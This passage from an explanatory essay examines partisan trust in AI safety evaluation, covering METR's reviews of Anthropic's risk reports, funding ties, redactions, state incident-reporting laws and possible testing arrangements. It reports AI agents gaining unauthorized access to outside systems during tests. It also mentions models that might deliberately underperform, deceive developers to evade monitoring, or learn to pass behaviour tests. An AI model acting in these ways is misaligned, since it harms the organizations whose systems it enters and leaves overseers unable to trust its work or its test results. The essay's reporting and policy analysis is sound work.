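Pew finished its second survey in February 2026, two months before Burns lost the job, so the center's troubles that year also can't explain why Democrats overtook Republicans in distrusting the government on AI. If anything, the timing suggests that many Democrats were already inclined to distrust a federal tester and now have better reasons to.

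Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their committees could demand the center's unpublished evaluations. If one showed an American model doing badly, it would be the center's first finding that politicians had much reason to fight over.

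## Company risk reports, outside reviews and incident disclosures

The federal testing center last published a main report on an American model in December 2024, so the public now learns about such models' dangers mostly from the companies that make them. The fullest accounts are risk reports, in which a developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic published its second in August 2026 and had METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, review parts of it.

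### What METR was asked to judge

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on July 15, 2026, including one that it used only internally. One danger it assesses is "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which a model with access to important work pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Such a model might, for example, deliberately do slightly worse work across many tasks. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that goes through the 186-page report for cybersecurity readers.

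Anthropic's argument has eight parts, of which these matter most:

- the models probably can't do much serious harm in secret;
- the faults that Anthropic knows about are unlikely to cause much harm;
- severe hidden faults that affect a model's behavior everywhere are very unlikely, and hidden faults that appear only in certain circumstances would probably do little harm;
- if a model did turn out to have such faults, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

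Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. Because Claude is Anthropic's own AI model, the review is unlikely to reassure anyone who already doubts the company.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have removed any passage from the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

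### Why METR agreed and still objected

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

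These judgments are compatible. A model that lacks the capabilities to do serious harm is fairly safe even if nobody has checked its safeguards. That safety lasts only until models gain those capabilities, and they become more capable every few months. The models in the report were three months old when the review appeared, and Anthropic had released newer ones by then.

A "low" risk rating is weak evidence if the methods behind it would miss most problems. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. The company's methods would produce a "low" rating 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, and 80 percent of the time when it is high. The rating should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 17 percent. A risk-limiting audit with a 5 percent limit provides much stronger evidence. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent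 chance that the wrong candidate had won should lower that estimate to about 1 percent after the audit confirms the result.

A report like this is weak evidence, so Democrats and Republicans who begin with different views of a company have little reason to change them, even if they all read it carefully and reason well.

METR had criticized Anthropic's arguments before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research and development. METR also published an updated review, expecting changes to that report.

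In November, METR reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger.

### What the public could not see

Jurkovic and colleagues read examples in Anthropic's internal report that the company had left out of the public one. The examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read the whole public report would therefore have thought too well of the monitoring, and could have found this out only from METR.

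Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the private material and share evidence and conclusions.

The first big assessment under closer access showed that this arrangement can limit what evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether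 its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

So METR saw more in November than in October, but readers could check less of its reasoning. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it, so an outsider might well have read it differently.

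The stated reason for the redactions is believable, since Anthropic has competitors who would like to know how it works. But they would also help a company with something to hide, and readers have only METR's word that the redactions didn't conceal a different answer. By contrast, when officials publish ballot images, they remove details that could identify voters, but anyone can still count the votes.

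### Two quotations from every review

Anyone who wants to use METR's reviews in an argument can choose which half to quote.

| METR's review | To argue that the models are safe | To argue that they aren't |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, on sabotage | The risk was very low | Several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The risk was low | Anthropic's report was "far from adequate" to rule misalignment out |
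| November 2026, on automated research | The risk was low | The models may have crossed a warning threshold |

All six statements are accurate. Some commentators reported both METR's criticism and its agreement that the risk was low. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post, includes the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". News headlines have less room. On the day of METR's November assessment, ABC News published *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Someone who read only that headline would not have learned that METR had also agreed that day that the risk from the July models was low.

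An election observer could cause the same trouble by concluding that the declared winner had probably won but that the count was too careless for anyone to be sure. Both campaigns would quote that conclusion in their advertisements. A risk-limiting audit avoids this because the auditors either confirm the winner or go on to count every ballot.

Either party might quote either half. Republicans who want faster development could cite the low risk, and Democrats who want regulation could cite the report's inadequacy. But the Trump administration has quarreled with Anthropic, so the administration's supporters might prefer the criticism, while Democrats who admired the company for standing up to the Pentagon might prefer the reassurance. The choice would probably depend on which company was under review and who was attacking it at the time.

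### METR's money and its ties

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, and METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the grant is for testing whether AI systems can act autonomously. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove.

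METR does, however, accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, calls this a payment in kind worth millions of dollars. Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to watch a company of thousands, and that Anthropic could end its access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research center where some of those employees work.

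Some reliance on free access is hard to avoid, because evaluators have to use a model to test it, and a financial auditor doesn't pay to see the client's books. But METR also uses the free access for its own research and engineering, which makes it harder to give up. Anthropic defines an evaluator's independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on how well it could manage without the free access.

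Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND program to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. This shows that METR and Anthropic share some backers, but it is not evidence that anyone influenced a finding. The complaint about authority seems stronger to me than the one about money.

A review that a company can cancel is a different thing from an inspection it has to accept, however honest the reviewers are.

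Political critics object instead to evaluators' affiliations. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators, including people at METR, had been attacked for ties to effective altruism as well as to the companies. Some White House officials thought the existing evaluation groups were too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the federal testing center. Christiano has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and a METR spokesperson told Curi that he did so after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

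These criticisms imply opposite errors. A reviewer who is too friendly with Anthropic would understate the danger, while one committed to effective altruism might exaggerate it. METR's October review doesn't fit either suspicion very well, since it harshly criticized Anthropic's report but still rated the risk as low. But people who already distrust METR can explain away whichever of those conclusions they dislike.

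METR's European-funded contract could make it look more respectable to Democrats and more suspect to Republicans, who trust the European Union to regulate AI much less than Democrats do. Hardly anyone outside the field knows about the contract yet.

Even a fully independent reviewer would struggle to reach a convincing verdict. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" at best. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behavior, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people are already talking about "auditing" when companies don't yet make the structured, standard claims an auditor could check. Election auditors rarely face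 this problem, because people agree on what it means for a candidate to have more votes.

### Company reputations by party

People's opinion of a company is likely to affect whether they believe the results it publishes from its own tests. Opinion of OpenAI has become more partisan. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios also reports widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which ranked 15th overall in 2026 compared with 68th for OpenAI, had a gap of only 1 point. Pew's surveys also found that a partisan gap had opened in confidence in AI companies generally.

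Politics is the obvious explanation for Anthropic's narrow gap. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios that AI firms other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right". Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons could have won over Democrats who would otherwise have soured on it along with the rest of the industry. If so, the narrow gap might not outlast the dispute, and it is little evidence of whether either party finds Anthropic's safety work more convincing.

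Judging by these figures, if OpenAI and Anthropic both published passing results on the same test, OpenAI's would probably persuade more Republicans than Democrats, and Anthropic's would persuade about as many of each. This is a guess, because the Harris score measures general reputation, including products and growth, and someone can admire a company's products without believing its safety claims.

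Trust can be low even when the gap between the parties is small. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Republicans were the most trusting party group, but their trust fell from 41 to 35 percent, the largest drop of any party group. A company that vouches for itself is therefore addressing a public in which most people, including most Republicans, don't have that trust in businesses.

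### Agents that left their test environments

Companies may be easier to believe when they report something embarrassing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI identified six more incidents in September.

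Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first looked for incidents in about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that this search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Preparing for an outside review therefore helped uncover an incident before the reviewers had seen the records.

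According to Anthropic, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. People disagree about how much this explanation excuses. Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the mistake "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from the letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

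The facts themselves don't seem to have become a party dispute. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported that members of Congress were demanding urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent it from happening again. On September 30, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, with Andy Kim of New Jersey as its senior Democrat, held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), the written statement of METR's president, stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done.

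Hawley is not a typical Republican on this subject. In 2025 he and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal testing program. The White House was much less inclined to step in and preferred the industry to police itself. One official told Curi that companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" if they thought the situation was so dire. The sharper disagreement was between some Republicans in Congress and a Republican White House, so Republican voters had no single cue to follow.

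It also helped that the companies had reported the incidents themselves. To call the story a hoax, a politician would have had to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic had invented damaging facts about their own products. Republican officials who affirmed Joe Biden's victory had a similar advantage, because they gained nothing by doing so.

### Did the incidents raise concern in both parties?

In an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rise in concern, but it is hard to tell how the rise divided by party because YouGov's February poll asked about trust instead. In that poll, 58 percent of Americans said they trusted AI not much or not at all, and Republicans were more trusting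 than Democrats (YouGov, 2026).

Gallup's figures suggest that Republicans became warier during the year. The share of all Americans who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. But comparing one year with the next can't show whether the change began in July, when the disclosures started.

YouGov's 24-point gap and the 9-point gap in the AI Policy Institute's June poll come from questions too different to show whether the incidents alarmed Democrats more. The June poll asked whether people were more concerned than excited, while YouGov's "very serious" figure counts only the most worried. The parties might have been 24 points apart on YouGov's question in June too.

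Much else happened before the September poll. OpenAI's six further incidents became news that same week. Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down, Trump was attacking AI "doomers", and candidates were campaigning against data centers. Some of these events would raise concern in both parties, and others, such as Trump's attacks, would probably lower it in one. To isolate the effect of the incidents, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people the same question just before and just after a disclosure, or to describe an incident to a random half of a sample.

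### What California and New York require

OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts largely by choice. California's SB 53 recognizes only four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
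- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the fourth can cover a near miss. The Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify, and Anthropic's four incidents probably wouldn't have either, since all of them involved unauthorized access rather than injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The largest developers must send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public will see only the state's yearly overview, not these summaries or the incident reports.

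New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish its own annual reports.

Democrats govern both California and New York. People were more likely to trust their state's vaccine officials when the governor belonged to their own party, so Republicans might be less likely than Democrats to trust an incident count from either state. Congress could also replace the state rules. According to Mowshowitz, a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden a good deal of state law.

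OpenAI has proposed a voluntary public reporting scheme in which outside auditors would help with complicated cases. Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety group SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but that "it's only based on their goodwill".

### Why an incident report can't reassure people as an audit can

In the MIT audit experiment, news of small errors didn't lower participants' confidence, but they had read that no outcome had changed. An audit that finds 100 miscounted ballots in a race decided by 20,000 votes also confirms who won.

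An election audit can confirm who won, but an AI incident report has no comparable outcome to confirm. When a company discloses that an agent entered someone else's system, readers learn that this can happen, but not whether the model is safe enough to use. Vote-counting errors can be compared with a 20,000-vote margin to see whether they could have changed the result, but there is no similar measure for judging whether four incidents are too many.

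Anthropic's search comes closest to an audit because it at least reports how many records the company examined. But the incident rate depends heavily on which records are counted, so a defender and a critic of the company could each quote a correct figure. The first search found three incidents in about 141,000 records, or one in 47,000. The last found four in about 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because Anthropic had added a huge number of records from other kinds of work, in many of which a model may have had no chance to reach the internet.

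The company also searched the records itself and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage of the scan had flagged. In an election, that would be a little like using a voting machine to recheck the ballots it could not read clearly. It may have been the only practical way to review so many records, but a skeptic has no reason to find it conclusive.

Companies that search hardest for incidents can also look worse in incident counts. Anthropic had three incidents to explain in July and four in September because it kept searching, while a developer that never searched would have had none. The state totals will also depend on how hard companies search. California and New York will have no earlier years to compare their first figures with, and the numbers may well rise as companies get better at finding incidents. Whichever party is out of power could present that rise as proof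 that AI is becoming more dangerous under the other party.

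## Ways of organizing evaluation that both parties might trust

No testing body has yet had to defend an AI safety evaluation during an election campaign, so there is no record of which kind of body both parties would believe. Election offices, accident investigators and auditors have faced similar suspicion for much longer, and AI evaluation could borrow at least six of their arrangements, most of which can be combined.

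### A Republican and a Democrat at the same table

In many American election offices, a Republican and a Democrat do some jobs together, such as carrying ballots in from a drop box or copying the votes from a torn ballot onto a fresh one that the scanner can read. The parties also send observers, who may watch and object but not touch the ballots. People only have to believe that each official would speak up if the other cheated, even if they think neither is neutral.

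People seem to find it reassuring when both parties are involved in oversight. In Cao and Athey's field experiment, a message about how both parties oversee elections raised trust by 5 points. In the study of risk-limiting audits by Dalela and colleagues, participants were more reassured by a sample size if all the parties had agreed on it. Neither finding shows that the gap in trust between the parties got smaller.

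Pairing also lets either party block a decision. In November 2020, the board that certifies results in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, had two Republicans and two Democrats. They split 2–2 on whether to certify the presidential count. A few hours later, after an outcry but no change in the ballots, they voted to certify it. The two Republicans then tried to take back their votes.

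A witness from each party could watch an AI test and confirm that the testers used the version of the model that the company sells, drew their questions at random from a sealed set and kept the bad runs along with the good ones. The witnesses wouldn't have to be scientists, just as poll workers don't have to be statisticians. But they couldn't judge whether the test itself is sound. They could watch an entire biology test and still not know whether a high score means the model is dangerous.

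### Boards with a party balance

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. The president nominates its five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Staff collect the evidence and publish most of it, and the members then vote on the probable cause. The board can make recommendations, but it can't fine a company or ground an airplane. Courts also can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives those it criticizes less reason to fight its findings.

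The board was at its best after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. Some Democrats blamed the derailment on the first Trump administration's repeal of a rule on train brakes. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, a Democrat, said publicly that the rule would not have applied to that train. She contradicted her own side, as did the Republicans who affirmed Joe Biden's victory in 2020.

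The case for the board as a model rests on episodes like this one and on how seldom politicians attack its findings. No pollster seems to have compared Republicans' and Democrats' trust in it. The board's job is also easier than an AI evaluator's in one important way, since nobody disputes that the train derailed, while an AI evaluator would often be warning about something that hadn't happened.

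The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has an even stricter party balance and a much worse reputation. No more than three of its six members may belong to one party, and most decisions need four votes. In a 2017 report, Ann Ravel, then a Democratic commissioner, calculated that deadlocks had risen from about 3 percent of substantive enforcement votes in 2006 to about 30 percent in 2016. Ravel was a critic of her Republican colleagues, who would say they were protecting free speech. Deadlocks could leave a complaint about a campaign unresolved for years. In 2025, several departures and Trump's dismissal of a Democratic commissioner left the commission with too few members to decide anything.

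Part of the difference comes from how many seats each party holds. If everyone votes with their party, a board divided 3–2 always decides as the larger side wants, while a commission divided 3–3 never reaches a decision. An AI tester with a 3–2 board would risk looking like an arm of the president's party, and one with a 3–3 commission might never declare that any model had failed.

To avoid this, the staff could publish the test score without a vote, and the members could vote only on what to recommend. A deadlock would then delay the recommendations but not the score. The NTSB does something similar, usually releasing its factual record before its members vote.

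Fixed terms are meant to stop a president from replacing board members who report bad news, but they have become a weaker protection. In May 2025, Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, before his term ended. In emergency orders that year, the Supreme Court also let Trump keep dismissed members of several other boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. Members of an AI board may therefore be removed early even if the law gives them five-year terms.

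### Putting the testing center into law

Congress could make the federal AI testing center harder to abolish by writing it into law, and members of both parties want to. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. In the Senate, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a similar bill in February, according to MeriTalk, and an earlier version had passed a committee by voice vote in 2024. Support for the center in Congress has therefore lasted through a change of president, while the parties' voters switched positions on whether to trust the government with AI.

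The House committee's bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. According to Transformer, House rules kept lawmakers from going above $20 million.

Writing the center into law would protect its existence better than its independence. Under the text before the House Science Committee (2026), the commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary, would set up the center inside NIST, so it would still belong to a department run by a member of the president's cabinet. Its legal status would not by itself stop a White House from replacing a director, holding back a report or taking over senior staff, as the administration was planning to do in October, according to Reuters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has been established in law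 since the 19th century and its commissioner has a four-year term, but Trump fired Commissioner Erika McEntarfer about a year and a half into hers.

The center also lacks power. Transformer points out that nobody in the government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government forced the company to take the model offline in June, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would make the center's tests compulsory before release. Even then, the center couldn't block a model, and a company could release its model anyway if the center missed its deadline. The tests would therefore matter only as much as the center's staffing allowed. In a dispute, one side could complain that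 the government had let an untested model through, and the other that it had wasted everyone's time.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote economic growth. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the plan by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to put mandatory testing in the Energy Department. That would address the complaint that the tester also promotes the industry, but the energy secretary, like the commerce secretary, answers to the president.

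A federally funded research center would be one step further from the White House. The government pays for such a center and sets its goals, and a university or nonprofit runs it, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department, mainly to make hiring easier. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government salaries, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. Because the government wouldn't employ the scientists directly, an administration would also find it harder to fire one of them over a result, though it could still decline to renew the center's contract. But the proposal presents the laboratory as support for one administration's agenda, including the promotion of American exports, which would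 associate it with a party from the start.

### Private verifiers with a government license

Under the fourth arrangement, the government licenses private organizations, and companies have to hire one. Federal regulators already rely on private laboratories such as UL to certify electrical equipment for workplaces, and hardly anyone thinks of this as political. The most detailed plan for AI is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as one part of a broader draft, which the pair had released earlier. The licensing would work roughly like this:

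- An organization applies with a plan that sets out its tests, methods and staff, and an official at the Commerce Department has to find that it is independent of the AI industry.
- The very largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, have to hire a licensed verifier.
- The verifier gets access to unredacted records and reports at least every six months. Its report has to describe anything that limited its access.
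- The official has to revoke the license if models that the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

The verifier has to send each report to the official and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't cut anything from it first. By contrast, Anthropic could have removed any passage from METR's October review. The rule on revocation also gives a verifier a reason to be strict, because it would lose its license if it missed a danger. It might well become too strict, as people do when only one kind of mistake can get them fired.

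The bill's standard depends partly on a value judgment, because it treats protection against catastrophe as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a model meets the standard, because one valued faster medical research more. Republicans and Democrats could disagree in the same way without either making an error that an auditor could find.

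Licensing would also make the verifiers depend on whoever was in power, because the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary who grants and revokes licenses. An administration that disliked METR could decide that METR wasn't independent enough because it uses companies' models for free, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether that was a principled judgment or a pretext. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in the earlier draft the testing center would have issued the licenses, which would have given it the same power over its private rivals. As a safeguard, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports of serious incidents and could sue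 over violations. Both parties hold some of those offices, so each party would have officials who could read the reports themselves.

Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. They register with federal regulators and take payment from the companies whose debt they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to mortgage investments that then collapsed. In August 2011 one of them, Standard & Poor's, lowered its rating of the US government's own debt for the first time. The Treasury said the agency had made a $2 trillion error, and the agency corrected the figure but kept the lower rating. Some Democrats called it the "Tea Party downgrade", while Republicans blamed Barack Obama's spending. The parties argued mostly about who was to blame for the downgrade, and less about whether the agency was biased. They might respond the same way to an AI company's failing grade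 if both had something to gain from it.

Bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them with Democrats in control. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that people in Congress saw a different bill, by Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, as the only one with a chance of passing before then.

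### Government rules or company rules?

The best experiment on whether people prefer public or private oversight of AI covers who writes the rules, not who runs the tests. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would be national or international.

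| Change to the proposal | All seven countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at safety, not innovation | +12.5 | +16.8 |
| Written by technology firms, not government | −2.9 | −2.8 |
| International, not national | +2.9 | +0.4 |

The figures are percentage points, and the last American one is too small to distinguish from zero. The 2,012 Americans cared a good deal about the rules' purpose and only slightly about who wrote them. In the MIT experiment, publishing an audit's results made people 22 points more likely to choose a county. The two experiments asked about different things, but they suggest that a tester's openness might matter more to the public than its legal form.

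Lundgren and Tallberg don't give American results by party. They expected people on the left to favor government rules more, but found only modest differences between left and right. That is mildly encouraging, but they pooled all seven countries and measured ideology with questions about incomes, ownership and welfare, so the result may not reflect how Republicans and Democrats differ. The American average could also hide opposite preferences in the two parties, as the average on outside contractors did in the audit experiment. Trump was president during the survey, so Americans who took "government authorities" literally would have understood it as his administration. People who trusted their government more also preferred government rules more strongly, so in the United States that preference may switch parties when the presidency does.

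### Several testers at once

The federal government crash-tests cars, and so does the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. A buyer who distrusts one tester can look up the other's results, and no national politician has made much of an issue of either. ABC News contrasts the government's published crash data with the far looser arrangements for AI. For AI, the second tester could be METR, a university or a foreign institute. Britain's AI Security Institute is already a more visible partner than the American center. According to Transformer, the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American center found.

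A second opinion helps only if it is independent. Suppose three testers each reach the wrong verdict 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will wrongly fail a safe model only once in a thousand tests. If they use the same flawed set of questions, they can be wrong together as often as one time in ten, and their agreement will seem like stronger evidence than it is.

Separate testers also disagree more often than people might expect. With those same error rates, three testers would split 27 percent of the time and five would split 41 percent, even if all were honest and fairly accurate. In a campaign, each side would quote the tester it liked. The rival vaccine advisers had a similar effect, giving many people a source they could believe and others a reason to ignore everyone.

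A foreign tester might also face partisan distrust, although having no stake in American elections should help. Republicans are already warier than Democrats of European AI regulators, and many might see a British finding against an American company as foreign interference. If British testers cleared the company, that might not reassure Democrats who thought the British government was trying to please the US government.

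Testers with an audience in one party can persuade people whom nobody else could reach, but they may face a backlash for it. On election night in 2020, Fox News was the first network to project, correctly, that Biden had won Arizona. Many of Trump's supporters were furious, some switched channels, and within months an editor who had defended the call was out of a job. A conservative testing group that failed a model popular with conservatives should expect a similar reaction.

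### Publishing the pass mark first

In a risk-limiting audit, officials set the risk limit before they examine any ballots. In Colorado, they also roll ten-sided dice in public to choose the starting number for the random sample, so nobody can pick the ballots in advance. An AI tester could likewise announce its method and pass mark months ahead, before anyone knows which company will fail.

Medical research offers good evidence that advance commitment makes results more trustworthy. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a federal institute. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main measure of success in advance, 17 of 30 trials showed a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterward. Other things changed in those years, but researchers who have already named their measure can't switch to one that makes the results look better.

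Whether it makes the *public* trust a result is a separate question. The closest evidence is again the small study by Dalela and colleagues, in which people liked sample sizes that came from an openly available scientific paper.

A company can also prepare for a test it knows about. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. The fraud was discovered after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI company wouldn't have to cheat on purpose, because training a model on similar questions could raise its score without making the model safer. The tester should therefore publish the kinds of question, the number of them and the pass mark, but keep the questions themselves secret until after the test.

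A tester can keep its questions secret until after the test and still prove that it didn't swap them. Before the test, it publishes a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file of questions. Changing one comma in the file would change the hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the questions. When the tester releases the file afterward, anyone can run the formula on it and check that the result matches the published hash.

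### When the outsider becomes the issue

The election reviews in Arizona and Wisconsin may have turned outside auditors into a partisan symbol. If so, a single notorious AI test could do the same to independent verifiers. Every arrangement that relies on outside evaluators has this problem, even if the government licenses them.

The damage to trust probably starts with how the outsider is chosen. Arizona's Senate Republicans picked Cyber Ninjas without Democrats' input. If leaders of both parties had to approve a list of verifiers, and the government assigned one from the list by lottery, neither a party nor a company could pick a friendly one. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own verifier from among the licensed ones. Switching to a lottery would be easy, although the companies would object to giving their secrets to an organization they hadn't chosen.

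It would also help if the first well-known result did not embarrass a company allied with one party. That depends mostly on luck, but it is more likely if a tester reviews several companies on the same day, including ones close to each party, than if it singles out Anthropic or xAI.

### What has to stay secret

Full publication is the most popular feature in the audit research, but it is the hardest to copy in AI evaluations. If a tester posted the exact prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, others could use them to get the same explanation. Counties don't face a similar risk, since posting their results doesn't help anyone steal an election.

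The conflict may be smaller than it looks. People in the MIT experiment rewarded counties for posting the results of an audit, but they weren't asked about posting every ballot or worksheet. An AI tester can nearly always publish the pass mark, the score, the number of questions, the version of the model, and who paid for the test. The dangerous material is mostly the questions and answers. Some of it can be published later, just as security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it, but a recipe for a pathogen can never be published.

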